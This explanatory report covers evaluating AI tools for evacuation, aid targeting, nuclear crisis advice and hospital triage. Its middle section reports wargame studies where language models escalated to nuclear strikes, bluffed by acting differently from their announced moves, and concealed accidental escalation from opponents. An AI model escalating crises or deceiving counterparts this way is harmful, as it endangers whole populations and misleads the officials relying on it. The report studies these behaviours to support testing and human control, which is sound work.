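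How likely a flood must be to justify evacuation depends on who is moving. Suppose evacuating a care home with 100 frail residents would kill four of them, and a flood that reached the building would kill 20. Evacuation saves lives only if the chance of such a flood is above 4/20, or 20%. For a healthy family next door, the journey might carry a one in 100,000 risk of death and the flood a one in 100 risk, so the threshold is 0.1%. If the chance of a flood is 10%, the family should leave and the residents should stay, with extra staff, generators and supplies.

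A system scored only on hazard prediction could give both households a perfectly calibrated 10% hazard probability. If an official then ordered everyone out and four residents died, the system's score would not change, because nobody would record those deaths as forecast errors. An assessor should ask the developer to count deaths and injuries caused by evacuation, including those in the following months, and to report those among frail people separately. Nursing homes also take longer to empty than houses, so their managers may have to decide earlier, when the forecast is less reliable.

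### Late orders and mistaken alerts in Los Angeles

The January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County produced both kinds of error within two days. The Eaton fire started shortly after 6 p.m. on 7 January. Residents of Altadena west of Lake Avenue received their first evacuation order at about 3:25 a.m., hours after people had reported fire there. Nineteen people died in the Eaton fire, all but one in west Altadena.

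In September 2025 the McChrystal Group, a consultancy, published an after-action review that the county had commissioned. The reviewers found outdated policies, inconsistent practices and weak communications rather than a single cause. Around midnight, fire department staff had suggested evacuating the foothill communities, but the order for west Altadena came about three hours later. High winds had grounded the aircraft that would normally have shown commanders where the fire was going.

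On the afternoon of 9 January, the county tried to warn people near a different fire, the Kenneth fire, but the message went to nearly ten million phones across the county and did not name the area in danger. *Sounding the Alarm* (2025), a report from the office of Congressman Robert Garcia, says that staff had drawn the correct, small area in Genasys software. The area probably failed to reach the federal system that sends alerts to phones, possibly because of a network fault, and the software did not warn the staff. Some people received the message again over the following days, probably because phone networks were overloaded or recovering.

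Neither review attributed the late order or the mistaken alert to AI. People decided when to evacuate west Altadena and wrote the mistaken alert, which conventional software then sent to the wrong area. RAND lists Genasys's products as AI-enabled, but its researchers found that most platforms of this kind use machine learning mainly to detect threats. A better fire forecast might have helped the commanders on the first night, but it could not have sped up an order that came hours after a suggestion from their own staff, and it would not have stopped the alert from going to the whole county.

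### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

After the mistaken alert, the county's emergency director begged residents not to turn off alerts on their phones. Research suggests the director had reason to worry, though people do not stop paying attention to alerts after one false alarm.

The strongest evidence of harm from false alarms comes from tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But people's impressions of how often warnings were wrong had little connection with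 the actual rate, so it is unclear how the false alarms affected them.

False alarms may matter less for hurricanes. In 1996, many people on the coast of the Carolinas evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which largely spared some of the places they left, and faced Hurricane Fran two months later. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that the false alarm had little influence on whether they left again. People have days to watch a hurricane forecast and judge for themselves, but may have only minutes after a tornado warning.

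In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether false alarms make people less likely to trust and follow later advice. Participants trusted and followed advice less when it produced many more false alarms, but small changes in the rate made little difference. Telling them the probability of bad weather improved their decisions more than modestly reducing false alarms did. The experiment was a computer task with no lives at stake. Including a probability in a warning, such as "three in ten", also makes it easier to explain afterwards why nothing happened.

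Officials therefore have little reason to protect their credibility by keeping quiet about a serious hurricane threat. For frequent warnings, however, the loss of trust is large enough to include in the cost ratio. PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a new economic model by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that counts lost trust along with injuries and the cost of evacuation.

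### Mapping damage and choosing who gets cash

Once the immediate danger has passed, organisations have to decide where to send crews, supplies and money. AI can compare satellite pictures from before and after a disaster and mark the damaged buildings much faster than people can visit them.

After a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues mapped the damage within two hours of receiving each satellite image (*Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, 2023). Later checks on the ground showed that the map had correctly marked 80% of the damaged buildings, and that 86% of the buildings it marked were damaged. At that accuracy, a map of a town with 1,000 damaged buildings would miss 200 and wrongly mark about 130. This is accurate enough for choosing which streets to visit first, but not for refusing a family's claim. Maps made this way may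 be less accurate after a flood, because water can ruin the inside of a house without the visible roof damage that a tornado causes.

The best-known use of AI to target emergency cash was in Togo during the Covid pandemic. The government had no up-to-date register of poor households and could not safely send people door to door. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how it chose recipients. Satellite images and survey data identified the 100 poorest districts. A model trained on a telephone survey then estimated each mobile subscriber's spending from their patterns of calls, texts and mobile money use, and the programme paid those estimated to spend less than $1.25 a day.

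The researchers measured exclusion errors, the share of the people the programme meant to help who would have missed out. The phone method reduced these errors by 4% to 21% compared with choosing people by where they lived. For example, if choosing by area missed 60 of every 100 intended recipients, the phone method would miss between 47 and 58. In practice, the phone method missed roughly half. It made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than a full register of households would have, but Togo didn't have one.

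Even these figures leave out some of the people most likely to need help. The telephone survey could not reach people without a phone, and recipients needed a voter card and had to register from a mobile phone. The error rate therefore omits households that met none of these conditions.

Later studies suggest that phone data are useful when better information is unavailable or too expensive. In Afghanistan, *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) found that phone records identified the very poorest households almost as accurately as surveys of their wealth or spending, and that combining the sources worked better than using any one alone. The paper tested the method only on households with phones. In Bangladesh, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone data with a short survey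 of household characteristics and with nominations by neighbours. The survey was the most accurate, though phone data could be more cost-effective in very large programmes.

Poverty is also different from disaster losses. A model trained on last year's spending cannot account for the stock a shopkeeper lost in a flood yesterday, and her phone records may stop. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the charity GiveDirectly combined poverty data with a damage map made using Google's AI to choose areas of Florida, then offered people there $700 through an app for recipients of food benefits. This missed poor families who did not have the app. Whatever the method, an agency can reduce exclusion errors by keeping some money for people who apply in person or are referred by local organisations.

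### When sensors, networks and data are missing

A disaster can disable a system just when people need it. Jensen and colleagues found that about 78% of the products in their survey need a continuous internet connection and only 10% work fully offline. Even if the local network survives, a product can fail because the disaster disrupts the supplier's servers. About two-thirds of the companies do not advertise 24-hour technical support.

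Losing a sensor can be more dangerous than losing the whole system, because the screen may still look normal. If a flood washes away a river gauge, software that keeps showing the last reading will make the river look steady. The assessor can test for this by replaying the records of a past disaster, removing each data source at the time it failed, and checking whether the system flags the gap. Staff should also practise issuing an order with the system switched off.

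Mistakes in ordinary triage usually reach patients one at a time, which gives staff a chance to notice a pattern. An evacuation alert reaches everyone at once, as happened in Los Angeles. Even a correct alert can cause problems. *A Decision-Support Agent-Based Framework for Evacuation Planning Under Compound Hazards* (2026), a review of evacuation models, cites evidence that warnings can make people leave simultaneously and worsen the first traffic jams. It also notes that a region's average clearance time can hide a neighbourhood that is cut off. Software should therefore show how many phones an alert will reach, which a second person can check in seconds, and block the alert if the target area is missing. Where time allows, officials can also evacuate one zone at a time.

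The problem of unrepresentative records is particularly serious in disasters because poor areas often have fewer weather stations, river gauges and past damage surveys. Cangialosi and colleagues found that hurricane track forecasts were more accurate when American coastal watches or warnings were in force, and they believe extra data from aircraft and other instruments explains the difference. Coasts without such flights probably get worse forecasts.

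AI may help fill some of these gaps. Nearing and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, found that an AI model could predict extreme floods up to five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could estimate them on the day, even on rivers without gauges. The evidence on heat is mixed. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles did relatively badly on everyday temperatures in parts of Central Africa, but made some of their largest improvements in predicting extreme heat in the same region. Many of the extremes there occurred in a single year, so a few events may have produced that result. An agency in such a region should compare the forecasts with readings from its own stations, however few it has, before setting a warning threshold.

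## Testing whether a model tends to escalate crises between states

Advice in a crisis between states is much harder to test than a flood warning, because a rival government may change its plans in response to almost anything another state does, whereas a hurricane does not change course when a city evacuates.

In the earlier example, a government must decide whether to put its forces on alert. Its rival has massed troops on the border, either to attack or because it fears an attack itself. The chances of war in the table are invented.

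| | The rival plans to attack | The rival fears an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the forces | 10% | 20% |
| Wait | 50% | 2% |

If q is the probability that the rival plans to attack, the chance of war is 0.20 − 0.10q with an alert and 0.02 + 0.48q without one. The alert is safer when q is above about 31%. This resembles the threshold for sending a patient to hospital, but nobody has the records to estimate the four percentages, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Unlike an illness, a rival can also adapt. If it learned that the government always waits below 31%, it could disguise its preparations. Restraint is therefore not a safe default, because a system that always advises it may encourage an attack.

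### Payne's simulated crises

Researchers use wargames to study such decisions. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known one with language models, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Newer models have since replaced all three.

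In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move (its signal) and chose its actual move (its action). The signal and action could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from an escalation ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They received a description of each action but not the number Payne had given it.

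| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return all forces to where they were before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, air strikes, all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, a threat against the opponent's forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mostly on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
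| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and other population centres |

Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The wins below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
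| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Action matched signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in 17% of its games, and opponents came to treat pressuring it as safe. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game, and its median highest action rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes on the 19th.

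When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but its more forceful actions mostly went further than it had announced. Gemini was hard to predict at every level and was the only model that deliberately chose to attack cities.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. For actions at 450 or above, the paper reports 18% in one part and 14% in another.

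### What the 95% figure counts

In the paper, both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games (20 of 21), and at least one side did so in every game. At least one side reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, also in 95% of games. News reports differ on which of the two 95% figures they give. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported the figure for use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put the figure for signalling in its headline and quoted Payne on use further down.

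The figure for use may be too high, because it counts every action at 450 or above, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. Some of the actions were also accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and this happened 46 times. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more severe. Three actions reached 1,000, and two of them were accidents that turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into attacks on cities. The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the table therefore reflects these accidents rather than its choices.

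The share of games that include a nuclear strike also sounds more alarming than the share of decisions that are nuclear strikes. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of games would include at least one. According to the LessWrong post, actions at 450 or above made up at most 11% of any model's choices.

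### What the game rewarded

The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and the bigger the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A big enough lead won the game outright. The victory conditions included no penalty for civilian deaths. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but a concession would have lost territory unless the opponent conceded even more. The models did not know the numbers used to calculate these gains and losses, but they could see how the territory changed after each turn.

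The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. No scenario without a deadline used such strong language, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the story. Payne acknowledges this, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the more likely cause. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

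All three models played under the same rules, so the rules can't explain the differences between them. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 against Claude reached 575, and Claude against Gemini reached 850. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters and that a model's behaviour depends on its opponent.

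### Where the escalation comes from

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, nuclear wargame specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) call Payne's work thoughtful but object to what others have concluded from it. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models produces data only about language models. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

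Their first point is a strong objection to using such games to predict what a president would do, but a much weaker one to using them to test a model, because the model's behaviour is what the assessor wants to know about. Their explanation of the escalation is plausible, but they did not test it.

League and Dawson (2026) replied with a rival explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* The two researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran their own game about a border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

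League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. If the goals turn out to be the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals in a crisis and an official asking for advice would normally state them.

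More concrete scenarios may also produce less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay gives no figures, so these results are hard to compare with Payne's.

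### The same question, asked again

Earlier research had found that models escalate unpredictably. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could take 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and the models were not told that they were in a simulation. All five models tested escalated to some degree, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

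*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five models gave inconsistent written recommendations even when the facts stayed the same, and that the differences went well beyond wording. The advice varied less when the models were asked how to respond to a specific incident than when they were asked about the crisis as a whole.

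The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the American think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. It put 151 situations to eight models, 76 of them crises that could escalate. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and repeated every version five times with the options in random order. In answers about escalation, the models chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and a nuclear threat 8% to 22% of the time.

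| | Gave the same answer all five times | Chose a nuclear option only some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

An official who asked DeepSeek once could easily have received a recommendation to use nuclear weapons that it would not have repeated if asked again. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

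The country a model advised affected the results more than the wording did. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Wording that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

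Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The list of options may partly explain this, because the format of a test can hide the advice a system would otherwise give, as it can in medicine. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

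Each question in the benchmark is separate, so no adversary responds to the model's recommendations. The benchmark can show that a model readily recommends threats, but not whether it would change its recommendations in response to a failed threat.

### Comparing models with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three GPT models advised the US president in the same simulated confrontation near Taiwan. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to choose holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon select targets.

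The models did not always respond sensibly to instructions. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, then their ships, and then to avoid escalation. Describing the simulated advisers as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A model asked to play both a hawk and a dove may therefore give similar advice in each role, so it is worth checking that the two really disagree before relying on them for both sides of an argument.

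Comparing a model's advice with that of experts can identify recommendations that experienced people would find strange. Agreement with the experts does not show that the advice is right, because they have never managed a nuclear war.

In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries took part in an exercise at George Mason University in Virginia against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to inspect it, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.

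The AI never made a nuclear threat, and the Russia specialists who reviewed the game found it too logical and measured. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation, which probably explains much of this restraint. Some participants felt it kept increasing the pressure whatever NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

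One game with one model cannot show how AI adversaries generally behave, but it shows how much the instructions matter. Payne's models played for territory and threatened nuclear war in every game, while this one was penalized for escalating and never did. Officers who trained only against a model penalized for escalating might be badly prepared for a reckless leader. The AI was the leaders' opponent, so the exercise also did not test whether they rely too much on a model's advice, which needs a separate test.

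### Instructions that reduce escalation

Instructions can restrain a model as well as make it more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral 7B, to repeat the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran the game ten times for each change they tried and measured the average severity of each nation's actions.

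| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add advice from research on escalation | – | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, though the original ten games had included only about six. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

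That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from one small model. More importantly, the score measures escalation but not whether a nation achieved its goals or defended itself. Disarming lowers the score, so a nation that gave up its weapons while a neighbour prepared to invade would appear to be doing well. A user can also remove the helpful instruction as easily as add it.

### Military use and human control

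Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. By 2025, according to Elbaum and Panter, US national security bodies had begun using business versions of ordinary chatbots, and developers were working on tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. Governments have published little about how much weight leaders give to the results.

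Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are North Korea and Israel. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle of human control for the United States and China. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

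If states keep these commitments, they would prevent a machine from launching missiles by itself, but they still allow a model to summarise the intelligence, estimate the rival's intentions or draw up the list of options. A president with ten minutes to decide may keep full legal control and still see only the three options that a model proposed. The nuclear commitments also don't cover conventional attacks, which could start the crisis.

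### Designing the test

An assessor can work around the lack of historical outcomes by writing the opponent's rules in advance and showing the system under test only what a government would see. Each scenario then has a right answer, although it is only as realistic as those rules. For example, a threat is needless escalation if the rival will withdraw unless threatened, but doing nothing is a failure to respond if the rival will keep advancing until someone stops it.

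The assessor should change one thing at a time and keep the rest of the crisis the same.

| What to vary | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Framing | Neutral wording; a claim that the state's survival is at stake |
| Deadline | None; a distant one; a decision needed this turn |
| Options | A fixed list; the same list with "none of the above"; free text |
| Goal | None stated; win the dispute; defend the border at the lowest risk of war |
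| Opponent | Withdraws if left alone; copies each move; exploits restraint; escalates by accident and says so |

The last opponent is included because of one of Payne's less publicised findings. When a simulated accident escalated a model's action, only that model was notified, and no model ever explained the accident to its opponent. A system advising on a real crisis should consider telling the other side about a mistake, and should take such a message seriously when it receives one.

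Each version needs many runs, because a system that recommends nuclear weapons 45% of the time could plausibly never do so in five runs. But more runs cannot reveal a bias present in all of them. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. They also found that in AI games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The assessor should therefore compare several models and invent crises that do not closely follow a famous one.

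Results for the two kinds of error belong side by side. Suppose two systems each face 100 rivals of each type.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated against a rival that would have withdrawn | 4 | 30 |
| Failed to respond to a rival that kept advancing | 60 | 10 |

A test that measured only escalation would strongly favour A. If the two types of rival are equally common, B is better as long as a failure to respond is more than about half as bad as a needless escalation. How bad each error is relative to the other is a political judgement, and so is the estimate of how many rivals are really aggressive. Officials who distrust a particular rival and officials who think it is mainly afraid should both help write the scripts, because a test written by only one group would favour the system whose behaviour fits that group's view.

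## Approving, limiting and monitoring the system in use

Even a system that does well in every test will sometimes give harmful advice. Before an organisation uses one, somebody has to decide which cases it may handle and on what conditions. Once it is in use, somebody has to find out whether it works as well in daily use as it did in the tests.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the idea to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator sets a goal instead of detailed rules, which soon fall behind changing technology, and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal.

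A safety claim for a system used in an emergency department has to compare it with present practice, for stated patients and conditions, because the department already misses some emergencies and can't claim that nobody will be harmed. For example, a hospital might claim that for adults who walk in when at least three triage nurses are on duty, nurses using version 3 of a triage tool will shorten the average wait and miss at most one more emergency in every 200 than nurses working without it. The claim includes this margin because no trial can show that two rates are exactly equal. Someone has to judge whether the shorter wait is worth that risk.

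A better average can hide harm to some patients. Suppose nurses alone recognise 660 of 1,000 emergencies, and nurses with the tool recognise 720. The tool may have helped them find 100 new ones while leading them to miss 40 they would have caught. If most of the 40 had a history of psychiatric illness, the hospital would be accepting worse care for those patients in exchange for a better overall result. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) recommends setting out such trade-offs openly, and gives the example of people who lose some privacy so that others are safer.

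The hospital then divides its main claim into smaller ones that it can check.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with the tool miss few or no extra emergencies | Comparison of days with and without it, in random order | Rare conditions; patients who die elsewhere |
| Patients with low ratings can wait safely | Records of who got worse in the waiting room | Winter, when waits are longest |
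| No group of patients is worse off | Missed emergencies and calibration by group | Groups too small to measure |
| Nurses overrule bad advice | Simulation with planted errors | Nurses may be more alert in a simulation |
| Nurses can manage without the tool | Switching it off in a simulated surge | A failure lasting days |
| The hospital will notice if the tool gets worse | Feeding faulty data to a copy of it | Faults nobody thought to simulate |

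Each doubt should lead to a condition of use or a plan to find out more. If the tests included no children, for example, the hospital should not use the tool for children.

### Two published examples

The University of York has helped to apply this approach to clinical AI. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician, a program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They defined four kinds of dangerous decision, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, and checked for them at 984,269 points in intensive care records. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions. The original program would have recommended 20,079, and a version retrained with penalties for them 18,929.

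This supports a claim that the retrained program makes 12% fewer of these decisions than doctors do, but not that it is safer for patients. The researchers counted the decisions in the same records they had used to train it, and no patient received the treatment it recommended. Nearly three-quarters of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions left low blood pressure with little or no treatment, and these tended to involve patients who were less ill. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately.

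A second project planned a safety case for software that listens to ambulance calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, report that operators miss about 25% of cardiac arrests. In an earlier Danish trial, the software recognised more arrests than operators did, but operators who received its alerts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. One possible reason is that too many false alarms made operators lose trust in the software. A safety case showing only that the software outperforms operators would therefore not establish that the ambulance service would benefit from using it.

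Sujan and colleagues, two of whom work for the developer, also wanted evidence that the software could handle calls in Welsh, for which there were few recordings. Standard templates might not have prompted them to study how operators use the alerts. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that existing methods for justifying the safety of the AI itself do not fully cover how clinicians work with it.

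### Whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as a British inquiry found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, has objected that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

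The defence of a written safety case is that other people can challenge its argument. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on how writing a safety case exposes risks that people had accepted without saying so. This benefit depends on someone challenging the argument, so the assessor should appoint a clinician with no stake in the purchase to write the case against approval.

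### Choices before launch

The safest way to start is silent running, in which the tool rates every patient but the staff don't see its ratings. This is the hospital's last chance to learn what happens to patients when nobody acts on the advice. If two patients a day have an emergency that the tool must not miss, the hospital will need five months to collect 300 cases.

Running a system silently, without showing its output to staff, can prevent a serious mistake. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) used the records of one Michigan hospital to check a sepsis warning system that was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all admissions.

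The tool may silently flag someone a nurse has just sent home. The hospital can ask a doctor who is not treating patients that day to watch the ratings and intervene if one suggests immediate danger. The hospital should record each intervention, because that patient's outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the tool.

A limited pilot then tests how staff respond to the system. Hospitals usually prefer to start with one department in quiet hours, which protects patients but gives little evidence of how staff will respond on a crowded shift. The pilot should therefore add busier shifts one at a time, and the approval should cover only the conditions tested in the pilot.

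**Changing the threshold** affects how many emergencies the hospital will miss, so a named committee should approve any change. A shift manager with a full waiting room has a strong reason to raise the threshold, and a supplier can change it by accident with a software update. The committee can approve a second threshold for days when the department is full, with a rule for when it starts and ends. Any new version of the model should go back to silent running, with its output hidden from staff, at least briefly.

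**Some actions should always need a person's approval.** A triage tool could be allowed to move a patient up the queue by itself, but never to send one home or lower the urgency rating a nurse has given. This rule is cautious about each patient, but moving too many up will delay everyone else, so a nurse should review these moves once they exceed an hourly limit. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that developers would have to show that a language model behaves safely under realistic uncertainty before it triaged patients alone, because success on carefully selected cases cannot reveal the relevant failures.

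### When the tool fails during a surge

Going back to the old method may take more staff than the hospital expects. Suppose 40 patients arrive each hour. With the tool, three nurses each need four minutes per patient, so together they can assess 45 an hour. Without it, they each need six minutes and can assess only 30. After three hours, 30 people, possibly including someone having a heart attack, are still waiting to be assessed.

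A fourth nurse would bring capacity to exactly 40, with none to spare when several patients arrive together, so the plan must specify where both a fourth and a fifth nurse will come from. It should also provide a recent printed copy of the queue and a quick first check for patients who need help immediately. Nurses who have used the tool for years may have become slower at working without it, so the hospital should time them in regular practice sessions.

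A partial failure, such as the loss of a river gauge in a flood, is harder to notice than a complete one. If a medical tool loses its link to the laboratory, it should show that blood results are missing and stop giving a rating if those results could change it.

### Why success can look like failure

Once staff act on warnings, the hospital's records no longer show whether the warnings were right. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records show ten deteriorations among 100 flagged patients, so a tool that was right 40% of the time appears to have been right 10% of the time. If the developer trains the next version on these records, it may underestimate the risk to such patients, as the old pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. Matthew Lenert and colleagues described this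 problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019).

Monitoring can also overstate the tool's accuracy. If the hospital counts a warning as correct whenever the patient goes to intensive care, and doctors send patients there because of the warning, the tool will appear accurate even if it flags patients at random.

Missed cases are hard to count for a different reason. A patient wrongly sent home may die at home or go to another hospital, and the first hospital may never hear of it. Some patients who return will see a different doctor, who may not think to report the earlier rating.

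The tool can also get worse while the software stays the same. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that performance may decline as populations, language and risks change, and recommends tracking versions and repeating validation periodically.

### Finding the missed cases

A hospital can phone patients a week after sending them home, but some of those who don't answer may have died. The hospital therefore also needs to search death registers and, where the law allows, the records of neighbouring hospitals. The study of American deaths after discharge could count these patients because it used insurance data, which cover patients wherever they are treated.

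Random audits find errors that nobody has reported. Some patients whom the tool rated as low-risk get a full examination from a senior clinician before they leave. A hospital with 20,000 such patients a year might audit a larger share of those whose scores were close to the threshold.

| Score | Patients | Audited | Emergencies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 8 | 80 |
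| Well below it | 16,000 | 800 (5%) | 1 | 20 |

The estimate is 100 missed emergencies, or 0.5% of the patients with low ratings. The second row's estimate is uncertain because it rests on one patient, who represents 20. If the auditors had happened to find none or three, the estimate for that row would have been 0 or 60.

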